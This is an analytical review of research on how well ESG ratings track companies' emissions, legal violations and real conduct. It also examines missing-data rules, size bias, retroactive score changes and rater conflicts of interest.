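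Any score that averages process and outcome can hide a poor pollution record. A company with 9 out of 10 for process and 2 for outcome gets 5.5, and so does a company with 2 for process and 9 for outcome. A buyer who sees only the average cannot tell a heavy polluter with good paperwork from a cleaner company with poor paperwork.

The weights can mislead as well. Suppose process and outcome scores are uncorrelated and equally spread out, and process has a weight of *w* in the average. Then:

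Share of the variation in the average that comes from outcomes = (1 − *w*)² ÷ (*w*² + (1 − *w*)²)

If outcomes and process have equal weight, outcomes account for half of the variation in scores. With a third of the weight, they account for only a fifth of the variation, and with a fifth of the weight, about 6%. A rater could therefore truthfully say that outcomes make up a third of its score even though its ranking mostly reflects process.

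Delmas and colleagues therefore warn against combining the two in a single index. An earlier case study of 15 chemical companies, *Measuring Corporate Environmental Performance* (Delmas and Doctori Blass, 2010), found that a company's rating varied a good deal depending on whether it was based on toxic releases and legal compliance or on the quality of the company's environmental policies.

Investors seem to have paid more attention to process than to outcomes. Companies that scored one standard deviation higher on process had market values about 6% higher relative to the cost of replacing their assets, while outcome scores had no detectable relationship with this measure. This doesn't establish that better processes raise a company's value, since well-run companies may have both better processes and higher market values.

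### What ESG funds own

Raghunandan and Rajgopal compared 147 US funds that described themselves as ESG funds with 2,428 other funds run by the same managers in the same years, from 2010 to 2018. This controls for differences between managers, such as one firm being more careful than another with all of its funds.

They took data on violations from Violation Tracker, the non-profit Good Jobs First's database of penalties from more than 50 federal agencies. They then calculated what share of each fund's holdings was in companies with a violation that year. A fund with $10 in violators and $30 in other companies would have a share of 25%.

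| Share of holdings in companies that... | Average, all funds | Difference for ESG funds (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| had any federal violation | 50.5% | +2.6 |
| had a labour violation | 36.9% | +3.8 |
| had an environmental violation | 15.1% | +1.3 (not statistically significant) |
| had a consumer protection violation | 13.1% | −2.3 |
| disclosed their direct carbon emissions | 62.6% | +9.3 |

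The labour result is the clearest. ESG funds held about a tenth more in companies that violated labour law than the average fund did. The companies they held paid larger environmental fines but did not break environmental law significantly more often, so this result is weaker than the paper's summary, which describes them as having worse compliance records. ESG funds did better on consumer protection. Raghunandan and Rajgopal suggest this is because consumer cases get more press coverage, which would make them easier for funds to notice.

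The companies in ESG funds had about the same direct carbon emissions as those in other funds, both in total and per dollar of revenue. Their indirect emissions, from suppliers, customers and business travel, were higher. Per dollar of revenue, the difference was about 14% of the average. The indirect figures are less certain because the companies that disclosed them make up only about a third of the average fund's holdings, and Trucost estimates emissions for many of the rest.

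Company size may explain part of the labour gap. The regressions adjust for fund size and for holdings in technology, fossil fuels and "sin" stocks, but not for company size. An employer of 200,000 people has many more chances to break labour law than an employer of 2,000, and the measure counts each as one violator. ESG funds also held more companies that KLD covered, and KLD began with the large companies of the S&P 500, so ESG funds may have favoured bigger employers. The study is therefore better evidence that the ESG label did not steer money towards law-abiding companies than that ESG funds sought out companies with poor labour practices.

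The researchers read the prospectuses of the 25 largest ESG funds in the sample and found that 22 gave ESG issues as reasons to buy or avoid a company without mentioning financial consequences. This weakens the defense fund managers could offer that they select for financial risk and never promised good conduct. When more ESG funds held a company, its conduct did not measurably improve, although it became more likely to disclose its emissions. This weakens a second possible defense, that managers buy flawed companies in order to improve them.

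The ratings may help explain these choices. ESG funds did hold companies with higher scores from KLD and from Asset4, now part of LSEG. The study found that these scores rose with the amount a company disclosed but did not fall in years when it paid more in federal penalties. Because the penalty test compared each company with itself over time, it does not show whether habitual offenders had lower scores than law-abiding companies all along.

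ESG funds that qualified for Morningstar's Low Carbon label held companies whose direct emissions per dollar of revenue were about a fifth below average, although the statistical evidence for the difference is weak. The result is partly circular, because Morningstar awards the label for low carbon risk and introduced it only in 2018, at the end of the study period. Still, a buyer who wanted lower emissions would have done better to choose a fund by this more specific label than by the word "ESG".

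### Do ratings predict later news?

George Serafeim and Aaron Yoon found evidence more favourable to the raters in *Stock price reactions to ESG news* (2022). They combined ratings from MSCI, Sustainalytics and Thomson Reuters into a consensus rating and compared it with later news about each company's environmental, social and governance record. The consensus predicted future news, but less well for companies on which the raters disagreed widely, according to an abstract of the paper (Serafeim 2020). A summary of the paper by Mirova, an asset manager, adds that higher-rated companies tended to get more positive news.

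News is a broader test than fines or toxic releases because it can cover a supplier's factory in another country or a scandal that broke no law. In a companion study of 3,109 companies, *Which Corporate ESG News Does the Market React To?*, Serafeim and Yoon (2022) used existing ratings to separate news investors could have expected from news they could not. Share prices reacted to the unexpected news, which suggests that the ratings contained some of what investors already believed. According to CXO Advisory's *ESG News and Stock Returns* (2021), the news came from analysts, the media, advocacy groups and regulators, not from the companies themselves. A company therefore could not produce the result just by issuing positive press releases, though journalists do report on targets and pledges.

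The result is compatible with the failure of KLD's strengths, because a consensus rating combines practices with past controversies, such as those behind MSCI's deductions, and can be predictive even if only one of the two is informative. If a company in the news for a spill this year is likely to be in the news for another next year, a rating that includes the first spill will help predict the second even if the rater's analysts have added nothing. Researchers could check this by testing whether ratings improve on a forecast made from last year's news alone, as Chatterji and colleagues did with last year's pollution.

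## ESG scores compared with greenhouse gas emissions

ESG ratings are harder to check against greenhouse gas emissions than against toxic releases. Only a handful of countries require companies in general to report their emissions, and a large part of the emissions connected with a company may come from its suppliers and customers. Most studies find that ESG scores contain little information about emissions, but there are exceptions, and some of the most quoted figures are narrower than they seem.

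### Whose emissions, and who counted them

Accountants sort a company's emissions into three scopes. An airline's Scope 1 emissions come from the fuel its planes burn, and its Scope 2 emissions come from generating the electricity it buys for its hangars. Scope 3 covers all other emissions connected with the business, including those from suppliers, staff commuting and customers' use of its products.

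Most of an oil company's emissions come from customers burning its fuel. *Limits to Private Climate Change Mitigation* (Elmalt, Igan and Kirti, 2021) gives the example of Shell, whose oil and gas production in 2017 was equivalent to about 455 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Shell's customers burn nearly all of that fuel, so a study limited to Scopes 1 and 2 would miss most of these emissions.

Many emissions figures are also estimates. *The anatomy of decarbonizing firms* (Coqueret, Giroux and Qiu, 2026) covers more than 22,000 listed companies worldwide from 2014 to 2023. The share of companies reporting their own direct emissions rose from 13% to 55%, with most of the increase in 2022. By 2023 these companies accounted for 83% of the direct emissions in the data. Estimates made up 96% of the Scope 3 figures.

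Estimated emissions can make an accurate ESG rating look wrong. If a data firm estimates emissions by multiplying each company's revenue by its industry's average emissions per dollar of revenue, two steelmakers with equal revenue get the same figure, even if one emits twice as much. A rater that correctly scores the cleaner steelmaker higher will then have scores that don't match the estimates.

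Reported emissions figures also have flaws. Coqueret and colleagues cite research finding that heavy emitters tend not to report their emissions when the models used to fill the gap are likely to underestimate them, and that companies often understate their emissions when no outsider checks the figures.

### Totals and intensity

As with the cement maker, a growing company cuts its total emissions only if its intensity falls faster than its sales grow. The table shows four scenarios for a hypothetical company that starts with revenue of $1,000 million and emissions of 500,000 tonnes. Intensity here is emissions per dollar of revenue.

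| What happened | New revenue ($ million) | New emissions (tonnes) | Change in total | Change in intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It sold more and ran slightly cleaner plants | 1,200 | 540,000 | +8% | −10% |
| The price of its product rose | 1,250 | 500,000 | 0% | −20% |
| Demand fell and its plants ran half empty | 800 | 450,000 | −10% | +13% |
| It sold its dirtiest plant to a rival | 700 | 250,000 | −50% | −29% |

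The two measures give opposite results in the first and third rows. In the second, intensity improves by a fifth although nothing changes at the plants. In the last row, both measures improve, but the plant is still running under its new owner.

Coqueret and colleagues found that companies whose share prices had risen over the previous year tended to lower their emissions intensity but raise their total emissions. A company's total emissions mostly reflect its size, so researchers comparing companies usually use intensity or changes over time. A finding about one of these measures may not hold for the others.

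### The largest emitters

Ninety-six producers of coal, oil, gas and cement account for about 70% of carbon emissions since 1850. Elmalt and colleagues studied the 52 of them that are investor-owned and had at least ten years of data. These 52 companies produced 27% of the world's emissions between 2002 and 2017.

The emissions data came from the Climate Accountability Institute, a non-profit, which multiplies the amount of fuel each company produces by a standard factor for that fuel. This method includes the emissions of customers who burn the fuel and does not depend on voluntary climate reporting. Elmalt and colleagues then tested whether companies with better Refinitiv scores had slower growth in emissions, allowing for factors such as company size and economic growth.

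An ESG score one standard deviation better was initially associated with emissions growth 1.1 percentage points slower. But the link weakened and was no longer statistically significant when researchers compared companies only with others in the same country, or compared each company with itself over time. Companies in some countries may have had both better scores and slower emissions growth for reasons unrelated to what the raters noticed about the companies themselves.

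Comparing each company with itself is most relevant to an investor who wants to reward improvement, because it tests whether a company's score rises when its emissions slow. Elmalt and colleagues found no sign that it does, but they acknowledge that 52 companies may be too few to detect a small effect.

The environmental score tracked emissions growth no better than the overall ESG score did, and even its emissions component had no significant relationship with that growth. The governance score had a slightly stronger link, of 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points, which was borderline statistically significant. Companies tended to have higher environmental scores if they said they recognised climate risk and reported environmental investments and partnerships.

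Even if the researchers' most favourable estimate were correct, the link between ESG scores and emissions would matter little. On past trends, the world had less than 14 years before the chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C fell below 50%. If all 52 companies raised their scores by two standard deviations and their emissions slowed as the estimate implies, their share of the remaining carbon budget would last about two years longer.

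This test is demanding because the emissions figures follow fuel production, so an oil company can lower them only by producing less or by shifting towards gas. A rater could correctly credit a company for a cleaner refinery and still fail the test. But the world has to burn less fuel to stop warming, and investors might reasonably expect a climate score to reflect whether a company is producing more of it.

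### ESG scores in a low-carbon portfolio

Scientific Beta's *Green Dilution* (2023) examines what happens when an investor wants both low emissions and good ESG scores. Scientific Beta designs stock indexes, so it has a commercial interest in how people build them. The study covers 1,470 large and medium-sized companies in developed countries and uses 25 scores from MSCI, Refinitiv and Moody's, each on a theme such as human rights or waste.

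They first built a portfolio that gave each company a weight according to its rank on carbon intensity (Scopes 1 and 2), with the cleanest getting the most. This cut the portfolio's intensity by 78% compared with an ordinary index. They then built 78 portfolios that averaged the carbon rank with the ranks on one or more ESG scores, and calculated how much of the cut had gone:

Share of the cut lost = 1 − (cut achieved ÷ cut achieved with carbon ranks alone)

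| Portfolio | Tonnes per $ million of revenue | Share of the cut lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary index, weighted by market value | 197 | 100% |
| Carbon ranks alone | 44 | 0% |
| Carbon and one MSCI score | 137 | 61% |
| Carbon and one Refinitiv score | 161 | 76% |
| Carbon and one Moody's score | 163 | 78% |
| Average of all 78 mixed portfolios | 196 | 99% |
| Worst half on ESG removed, then carbon ranks alone | 45 | 1% |

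The study's best-known figure, a 92% loss of the carbon benefit, is an average of two measures. The loss was 99% on carbon intensity itself and 85% on a measure of how consistently a portfolio gives less weight to higher-carbon companies.

Random numbers would have produced about the same losses, so the losses don't show that ESG scores steer money towards polluters. A portfolio with equal amounts of every company had an intensity of 248, higher than the ordinary index because smaller companies tended to be more carbon-intensive. Combining carbon ranks and random ranks equally would give an intensity of 146, the midpoint between 44 and 248, and a loss of 67%. The average loss from adding one real ESG score was 71%. MSCI's scores did slightly better than random numbers would have, and Refinitiv's and Moody's did slightly worse.

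The loss is so large mainly because the mixed portfolios gave a lot of weight to ESG scores, which are unrelated to carbon. Many combined several ESG scores, leaving carbon with a fifth of the weight or less. Felix Goltz, Scientific Beta's research director, explained in Sustainability Beat's *High-scoring ESG companies have similar pollution rates to lower-ranked peers* (2023) that a high-emitting company may be very good at governance or at keeping employees satisfied.

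The environmental scores' average rank correlation with carbon intensity was −0.24 for MSCI, 0.04 for Refinitiv and 0.12 for Moody's. For a useful guide to low carbon, it would be close to −1. The correlations are weak partly because Refinitiv's environmental scores, like MSCI's overall ratings, compare companies within their own industry. Such scores could rank every company correctly against its competitors and still appear unrelated to carbon across the whole market.

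The last row of the table shows that investors can keep almost all of the carbon cut if they first remove the companies with the worst ESG scores and then weight the rest by carbon alone. Removing the bottom 20% to 30% was enough to match the mixed portfolios' average ESG score. The exclusions barely affect the carbon cut because ESG scores are unrelated to carbon, so clean and dirty companies are removed in roughly equal measure.

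### Promises and later emissions

*Future of Emissions* (Brøgger and van Binsbergen, 2025), first circulated in 2022, found that higher environmental ratings predicted higher emissions and therefore did not give early notice of cuts. Lower emissions did predict higher ratings later, so raters were responding to what companies had already done.

Both can be true even if companies are honest. If a power company shuts a coal plant for a year of repairs, its emissions fall and its rating may rise, even though the plant will restart. A rater that rewards last year's fall in emissions will sometimes reward a temporary one. Brøgger and van Binsbergen propose futures contracts on each company's emissions as an alternative. Traders would bet on a company's emissions in a later year, and the price would serve as a forecast by people who lose money if they are wrong.

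*Tilting the wrong firms* (Bams and van der Kroft, 2022) reports that ratings from Refinitiv, MSCI and FTSE are inversely related to companies' sustainability performance, because the improvements companies promise do not arrive even up to 15 years later. Investors who buy highly rated companies therefore end up with less sustainable ones. The paper covers sustainability in general, so it is less direct evidence about greenhouse gases than the studies that measure emissions in tonnes.

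*Tilting the Wrong Firms* (2026), a later paper of the same title, describes how a promise is supposed to lead to results. A company adopts a health and safety policy, later adds safety teams and training, and eventually has fewer accidents. Big changes take time because companies have to develop new technology or wait for existing equipment to wear out. This is a fair reason to give some credit for plans. A cement kiln can last longer than the 15-year test, but a great deal of other equipment can be replaced in that time. In 2022, only promises from about 2007 or earlier had 15 years of results to test, and companies may have made more careful promises since.

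### Claims and performance in Europe

*What you see is not what you get* (Kathan, Utz and colleagues, 2025) separated what companies claim from what they do, using data on 848 companies from the STOXX Europe 600 index between 2015 and 2023. Its measure of "apparent performance" combined six items, such as having an emissions target or a water efficiency policy. "Real performance" combined Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions intensity with four counts of incidents, such as damage to landscapes, that the data firm RepRisk recorded.

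| Rater's overall ESG score | Correlation with apparent performance | Correlation with real performance |
|---|---|---|
| LSEG | 0.57 | −0.26 |
| Bloomberg | 0.38 | −0.18 |

Apparent performance rose by about 40% over the period, while real performance hardly changed. The researchers also collected 417 cases of alleged greenwashing, which means making a company look greener than it is. Of these, 246 were in the quarter of observations with the highest LSEG scores and 23 were in the lowest quarter.

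The 0.57 partly reflects overlapping data. LSEG supplied the data on targets and policies that make up apparent performance, and it uses similar data in its own scores. Bloomberg's 0.38 is therefore the fairer figure.

The −0.26 correlation is with a weighted mix of incidents and emissions, not just emissions. Kathan and colleagues chose the weights that best predicted how serious the greenwashing accusations were, and incidents got more weight than carbon. Supply-chain incidents had a weight of 0.86 and landscape damage 0.62, compared with 0.13 for Scope 1 intensity and 0.14 for Scope 2. Large companies attract more press coverage and tend to have higher ESG scores, so some of the negative correlation may reflect company size.

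Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki (2026), in *Same Firms, Different Verdicts*, used carbon alone as their measure of performance. They took 200 large European companies, 50 each from energy, materials, industrials and utilities, and calculated a gap for each one in 2023:

Gap = environmental score − carbon performance

Both terms are measured in standard deviations from the sector's average, and lower Scope 1 and 2 intensity means better carbon performance. The researchers call a positive gap greenwashing. They calculated the gap once with grades from CDP, a non-profit that asks companies about climate change and grades their answers, and once with LSEG's environmental scores.

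With CDP's grades, companies in leading national stock indexes such as the FTSE 100 had gaps 0.78 standard deviations wider than other companies. With LSEG's scores, the difference was 0.02. The companies and their emissions were the same, so a researcher would have concluded that prominent companies greenwash more only if they used CDP's grades. Companies that got more of their energy from renewable sources had smaller gaps with both sets of scores, which is partly automatic because buying renewable power can lower Scope 2 emissions.

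The two versions of the gap had a correlation of 0.54, which overstates how far they agree because both subtract the same carbon figure. That shared figure alone would produce a correlation of 0.5 even if the two scores were unrelated to each other and to carbon.

"Greenwashing" is also a strong word for what this gap measures. A steelmaker that reports its high emissions fully and honestly can earn a good grade from CDP, and so have a large positive gap, without misleading anyone.

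### Evidence that better scores go with cuts

The same study's figures suggest that CDP's grades are weakly related to carbon performance. If the two were unrelated, the gap between them would have a standard deviation of about 1.41. The actual figure was 1.27, which implies a correlation of about 0.2 between a better grade and lower carbon intensity than others in the sector.

Coqueret and colleagues found that, among companies that reported their own emissions, those with higher environmental scores from ISS made larger cuts the next year, in both total emissions and emissions intensity. This held after controlling for past emissions, industry, region and many financial characteristics. Past emissions were by far the best predictor of future levels, much as past pollution records were better predictors than KLD's ratings.

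External checks on a company's plans also seem to matter. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) reviews companies' emissions targets and approves those it judges to be in line with the Paris climate agreement. Companies with approved targets cut both total emissions and emissions intensity faster than others, but they might have done so anyway, since a company that already plans to close its coal plants would find it easy to set such a target.

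To get around this, Coqueret and colleagues looked for something that pushed companies towards targets for reasons unrelated to their own plans. They used a joint reporting system for cities and regions that CDP and ICLEI, a network of local governments, launched in different countries at different times from 2018. Exposure to the system raised the share of companies with approved targets by 3.7 percentage points and lowered emissions intensity by 0.047% a year across all exposed companies. If the whole fall came from the companies that the system persuaded to adopt targets, the effect on each was:

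0.047% ÷ 0.037 ≈ 1.3% a year

The paper's figure before rounding is 1.26%. Its estimate for total emissions was close to zero and not statistically significant, so the targets appear to have made companies more efficient without clearly reducing their total emissions.

The intensity result depends heavily on the assumption that the reporting system affected emissions only through these targets. Dividing by 0.037 multiplies the measured effect by 27, including any part that came through other routes, such as local officials pressing companies to save energy. Nearly 90% of the exposed companies were also in countries that joined in 2018, so any other change in those countries around that time could distort the result. The most obvious such change would be stricter environmental policy, but the researchers found no sign that it coincided with the launches.

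The kind of data may partly explain why higher scores predict larger emissions cuts in this study but higher emissions in Brøgger and van Binsbergen's. When Coqueret and colleagues looked at companies whose emissions figures were all estimates, higher environmental scores no longer predicted cuts in total emissions, and they predicted rising emissions intensity. These were different, mostly smaller companies, so the estimates may not be the only reason the results changed. A study that mixes the two groups could find either result.

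Past emissions also matter because heavy emitters have more room to cut, and Coqueret and colleagues compared companies with similar past emissions. If a highly rated company cuts its emissions from 10 million tonnes to 9 million, it still emits nine times as much as a poorly rated one that stays at 1 million. This would count in favour of the rating in a study of changes in emissions, but against it in a study of emission levels.

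The conflict with Elmalt and colleagues is easier to explain, because they counted emissions from the fuel that customers burn, while Coqueret and colleagues' main results cover Scopes 1 and 2. An oil company that stops burning off unwanted gas at its wells cuts its direct emissions even if it sells more oil for customers to burn.

Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2025) found in *Carbon Burden* that a climate score is one of the predictors of American companies' emissions. They also predict that the 30 largest emitters will account for all the decarbonisation of American companies by 2050. A score could therefore work reasonably well for thousands of companies and still be of little use for the climate if it fails for the few largest emitters.

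### Risk to the company as a defence

Raters can respond to these studies as MSCI did, by saying that their scores measure risk to the company and not the company's impact. Mirova's *What You See Is Not What You Get* connects Kathan and colleagues' results to this distinction.

The reply answers some of the evidence well. In *Carbon Burden*, Pástor and colleagues estimate that the future emissions of American companies will do damage worth 131% of their total stock market value. For 77% of the companies, the damage exceeds the value of the whole company. If shareholders expected to pay for it, those shares would be close to worthless. Investors evidently expect other people to bear most of the cost, so an accurate rating of risk to shareholders could leave out most of the harm.

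The reply works less well for companies in the same industry. Suppose a government charges $50 per tonne of emissions. A steelmaker that emits 500 tonnes per $1 million of revenue pays 2.5% of its revenue, and a competitor that emits 200 tonnes pays 1%. The dirtier company has the larger financial risk, unless it operates where there is no charge or can pass the cost on to its customers. Carbon risk scores should therefore correlate at least moderately with emissions intensity within an industry, and a company's score should tend to improve as its emissions fall. Elmalt and colleagues did not find that improvement among fossil fuel and cement companies. This is weaker evidence against the scores as measures of risk than as measures of impact, because customers burn most of the fuel and may bear much of any charge.

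The reply also suits some raters better than others. MSCI and Sustainalytics say that they rate financial risk, but Elmalt and colleagues tested Refinitiv's environmental score, which they describe as reflecting how a company's operations affect the environment. Emissions are a fair test of a score with that purpose.

Buyers may misread ESG scores as a measure of climate impact, and marketing can encourage the mistake. Scientific Beta reports that climate investment products commonly advertise a strong ESG rating as proof of good behaviour. One family of S&P climate indexes has to keep its average ESG score at or above that of the ordinary index. A buyer could easily take that rule as a further guarantee that the index is green, but the correlations between ESG scores and emissions suggest that it guarantees almost nothing about carbon. Elmalt and colleagues found that the large fossil fuel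 and cement producers had better environmental scores than listed companies in other industries. A financial analyst might be able to defend those scores, but a saver who reads them as a measure of climate impact would wrongly conclude that these producers do less damage to the climate than the other companies.

Mirova notes that the distinction between risk and impact is central to the European Union's regulation of ESG ratings, which applies from 2026. Clearer labels could stop some buyers from misreading the scores, but they would not show which companies are cutting emissions. Elmalt and colleagues point out that investors can already look that up for the largest emitters, because outside researchers publish each company's emissions.

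## How disclosure, company size and conflicts of interest shape ESG scores

ESG scores are often poor guides to emissions and legal violations. Researchers have found several influences on the scores that have little to do with a company's conduct. Raters have to guess when data are missing, large companies can afford to report more, raters sometimes change old scores, and some raters have business or ownership ties to the companies they grade.

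### How raters treat missing data

Companies leave many of a rater's questions unanswered, and the rater has to put something in the gaps. Until 2020, Refinitiv gave a company 0.5 on any yes-or-no item it had not reported on, halfway between 0 for a bad answer and 1 for a good one. In April 2020 it lowered this to 0 to encourage disclosure, according to Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021), in *Is History Repeating Itself?*

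Suppose a rater looks for ten policies. A small manufacturer has eight of them but has published only three. A larger rival reports that it has six and lacks the other four. If the rater gives half a point for each policy a company doesn't report on, the small company scores 3 + (7 × 0.5) = 6.5 out of 10 and the rival scores 6. If the rater gives no points for unreported policies, the small company scores 3 and the rival still scores 6. The company with more policies drops from slightly ahead to far behind, even though neither company's policies or disclosures have changed.

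Both rules can produce wrong scores. Half marks let a company with no policies score 5 by disclosing nothing. Zero is probably the better guess for a large listed company, which has a strong incentive to publicise any policy it has, but it is a worse guess for a small one. A rater could avoid guessing by publishing a range, which would be 3 to 10 for the small manufacturer. This would be honest but of little use to an investor who needs to rank companies.

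The effect on real scores can be large. When Berg, Fabisik and Sautner downloaded Refinitiv's data in February 2021, the gold miner Petropavlovsk had an average score of 30.8 for the years 2011 to 2016. Six weeks later, after Refinitiv had deleted some of the underlying data, its average for the same years was 6.9.

### Why larger companies score higher

A company with 100,000 employees can pay a team to fill in raters' questionnaires and write a sustainability report, while a company with 500 usually can't. *The Influence of Firm Size on the ESG Score* (Drempetic, Klein and Zwergel, 2020) tested whether this difference affects scores from ASSET4, the rater that later became Refinitiv. ASSET4 had 157 active indicators on environmental, social and governance matters, so companies had a lot to report.

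They found that companies tended to score higher if they were larger, had more resources to provide ESG data, or had more data available. The last result is partly built into the method, because a company can't earn full marks on an item the rater has no data on.

Drempetic and colleagues explain the pattern through organisational legitimacy. Large companies are more visible, so they face more pressure to show that they meet society's expectations. This explanation leaves open whether large companies behave better or only document more. If they mostly document more, an investor who buys the top-scoring tenth of the market will get large companies that are good at reporting.

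*The influence of firm size on ESG score controlling for ratings agency* (2022) found that larger companies scored higher with every rater it covered, but the strength of the relationship varied by rater. If large companies scored higher only because they behaved better, the raters should have differed less, although some variation would remain because they cover different topics. For many combinations of rater and industry, the study found no significant relationship. Dividing the data this finely makes real effects harder to detect, but the result suggests that the size effect is stronger in some combinations than in others.

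*Size bias in Refinitiv ESG data*, by Dobrick, Klein and Zwergel, found that Refinitiv's scores still had a size bias, although Refinitiv said in 2022 that it had dealt with the problem. The bias had grown since 2019, according to a summary of their work in Mirova's *Size Bias in Refinitiv Datasets*. The researchers measured size in several ways, including employees, assets and revenue.

Berg, Fabisik and Sautner found that larger companies tended to gain from Refinitiv's 2020 changes relative to smaller ones. The gain came mostly from environmental scores, and larger companies lost ground on social and governance scores. The new penalty for blanks may have contributed to the gain, but it can't be the whole explanation, because it should have helped larger companies on all three scores if they report more on everything.

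### Rewritten scores and stock returns

Refinitiv applied its 2020 rules to past years as well as to new scores. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner measured the effect by comparing a copy of the database they had kept from September 2018 with one from September 2020. The two copies had nearly 30,000 annual scores in common, covering 2011 to 2017.

The median overall score was 18% lower in the new version, and the median environmental score was 44% lower. Companies' scores changed by different proportions, which altered their ranking. Only about 70% of the scores in the top tenth of one version were also in the top tenth of the other.

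The researchers then tested whether companies with higher scores later had higher stock returns. They used the average of the environmental and social scores and adjusted for factors such as company size, profitability, industry and country. In the original data, there was almost no relationship. In the rewritten data, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with annual returns 0.94 percentage points higher. An investor who ran this test in 2020 would have concluded that responsible companies made better investments, but investors who had followed the scores as first published would not have earned the extra return.

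Changing how a rater scores blank items can create such a link. In a hypothetical example, a rater checks four companies on ten yes-or-no items, first giving half marks for blanks and later giving none.

| Company | Yes | No | Blank | Return the following year | Original score | Rewritten score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fir | 6 | 4 | 0 | 12% | 6 | 6 |
| Elm | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4% | 6 | 3 |
| Oak | 5 | 5 | 0 | 12% | 5 | 5 |
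| Pine | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4% | 5 | 2 |

On the original scores, the top two companies (Fir and Elm) return 8% on average, and so do the bottom two. On the rewritten scores, the top two are Fir and Oak, which return 12% on average, while the bottom two return 4%. The rater has created an apparent advantage of eight percentage points without learning anything new about the companies. The advantage appears because the companies that disclosed more had better returns, which could be a coincidence.

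Berg, Fabisik and Sautner suspect that Refinitiv had a commercial motive for its changes. Investors choose between raters partly by how well their scores predict returns, so a rater gains from a stronger link between its scores and returns. When a company's shares had done well in a given year, Refinitiv's changes tended to improve the company's environmental and social scores for that year relative to other companies' scores. They found no such pattern for the overall score or for governance, where they think raters have less room for interpretation.

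They could not see how Refinitiv chose its new industry weights, so the motive remains an inference. A rater could also get a misleading result without intending to. Suppose it tries 20 sets of weights that have no real connection with returns and keeps the one that works best on past data. If the 20 tests are independent and each has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant positive link by luck, the chance that at least one does is:

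1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%

In the largest study of ESG ratings and stock returns, Alves, Krueger and van Dijk (2025) examined seven raters and more than 16,000 stocks in 48 countries. They found very little evidence that the ratings were related to returns between 2001 and 2020, though noise in the ratings could hide a modest relationship.

Refinitiv also kept changing old scores without announcing it. Between 9 February and 23 March 2021, 86% of the scores for 2011 to 2017 changed, although Refinitiv had altered the underlying data for only 6% of them. The changes were less serious than the 86% suggests, because the scores are percentile ranks and new data on one company can slightly shift the scores of many others. At least 98% of the companies in the top tenth stayed there. But Refinitiv had told customers that scores more than five years old were final. In January 2021 it began to sell a separate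 subscription to scores as they stood on past dates.

Outcome data can change as well. Refinitiv's figure for the 2011 to 2017 direct emissions of the companies in the study rose from 24.4 billion tonnes in the November 2019 data to 31.0 billion in the February 2021 data. Most of the increase came from filling gaps, which improves the data, but a researcher who tested ESG scores against emissions could have got different results depending on when they downloaded the data.

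### Ties between raters and the companies they rate

Credit raters have a conflict of interest because the companies they rate pay them. ESG raters mostly avoid this conflict because investors pay them, but an ESG rater's owners and sister businesses may still profit when a company gets a good rating.

In *The Determinants of ESG Ratings*, Tang, Yan and Yao (2025) studied companies that share an owner with their ESG rater, which they call the rater's sister firms. An investment firm that owns part of both a rater and a carmaker, for example, may benefit if a good rating raises the carmaker's share price. They found that sister firms got higher ratings than similar companies, and that the advantage was greater where the shared owner held a larger stake in the rater.

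Higher ratings for a rater's sister firms, the companies that share an owner with it, would be weak evidence of bias on their own, because big investment firms may simply prefer well-run companies. The researchers therefore used the acquisition of a rater, which gave it new owners and so new sister firms. According to Mirova's *The Determinants of ESG Ratings*, these companies got higher ratings only after they became linked to the rater. The extra credit was concentrated in topics that the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board classes as financially immaterial for the company's industry, where investors would be less likely to notice it. Sister firms later had more bad news about their environmental and social conduct, which is hard to explain if they had deserved their ratings. The study covers only one major rater, so it does not show how common the problem is.

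*Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?* (Li, Lou and Zhang, 2024) examines ESG raters whose parent companies sell other services to the companies they rate. In 2019, Moody's bought a majority stake in Vigeo Eiris, and S&P bought RobecoSAM's rating business. Companies that already paid Moody's or S&P for credit ratings then became indirect clients of an ESG rater.

Li and colleagues compared each company's rating with the consensus of Refinitiv, MSCI and Sustainalytics, and then compared clients with non-clients before and after the takeovers. Suppose both groups matched the consensus before the takeovers, but afterwards clients score 5 points above it and non-clients 1 point. The estimated effect is 5 − 1 = 4 points. Subtracting the consensus removes real improvements that the other raters also noticed, and subtracting the non-clients' gain removes any general increase in the rater's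 generosity.

Mirova's *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?* puts the effect of commercial ties at about 17% of a standard deviation of the gaps between these raters' scores and the consensus. The effect was about twice as large for the third of clients with the closest credit-rating relationships as for the third with the loosest. Conflicts of this size explain only a small part of why raters disagree, but they push the scores of one group of companies in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel out when an investor holds many of those companies.

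Clients' ESG ratings became worse at predicting later ESG news, and higher ratings went with higher future emissions. This is evidence against a more innocent explanation for the higher ratings, that credit analysts pass private information about clients to their ESG colleagues, which should have made the ratings more informative. Both sides also appear to have benefited from the higher ratings. The clients issued more green bonds, which raise money for environmental projects, and Moody's and S&P kept more of their credit-rating business. The researchers acknowledge that they could not observe how the companies made these decisions or rule out every other explanation, such as a change of method that happened to suit the kind of company that buys credit ratings.

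Some raters also earn money by licensing ESG stock indexes, which sell better if they perform well. Mirova's *ESG Ratings of ESG Index Providers* summarises a study by Agrawal, Liu, Rajgopal and others, who found that raters with a strong interest in index licensing gave higher ratings to companies whose shares had done well. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner found the same pattern in Refinitiv's rewritten scores.

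Commercial ties do not always lead to higher ratings. Deloitte China rates companies on ESG matters and audits some of them, and *Navigating New Waters* found that the firm did not inflate its audit clients' ratings. This may be because an audit firm's business depends on a reputation for independence, but evidence from one firm in one country is not enough to confirm that explanation.

### MSCI's upgrades and Tesla's removal from an index

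"The ESG Mirage", a Bloomberg investigation by Simpson, Rathi and Kishan, examined the reasons MSCI gave for every upgrade of an S&P 500 company from January 2020 to June 2021, 155 companies in all. MSCI cited an actual cut in emissions for only one of them, and policies on ethics and corporate behaviour for 51. Some of those policies banned things that were already crimes, such as bribery.

MSCI upgraded McDonald's in 2021 after dropping carbon emissions from the company's rating, because it judged that climate change posed neither a risk nor an opportunity for the company's finances. MSCI also credited McDonald's for its handling of packaging waste, including recycling bins in France and Britain.

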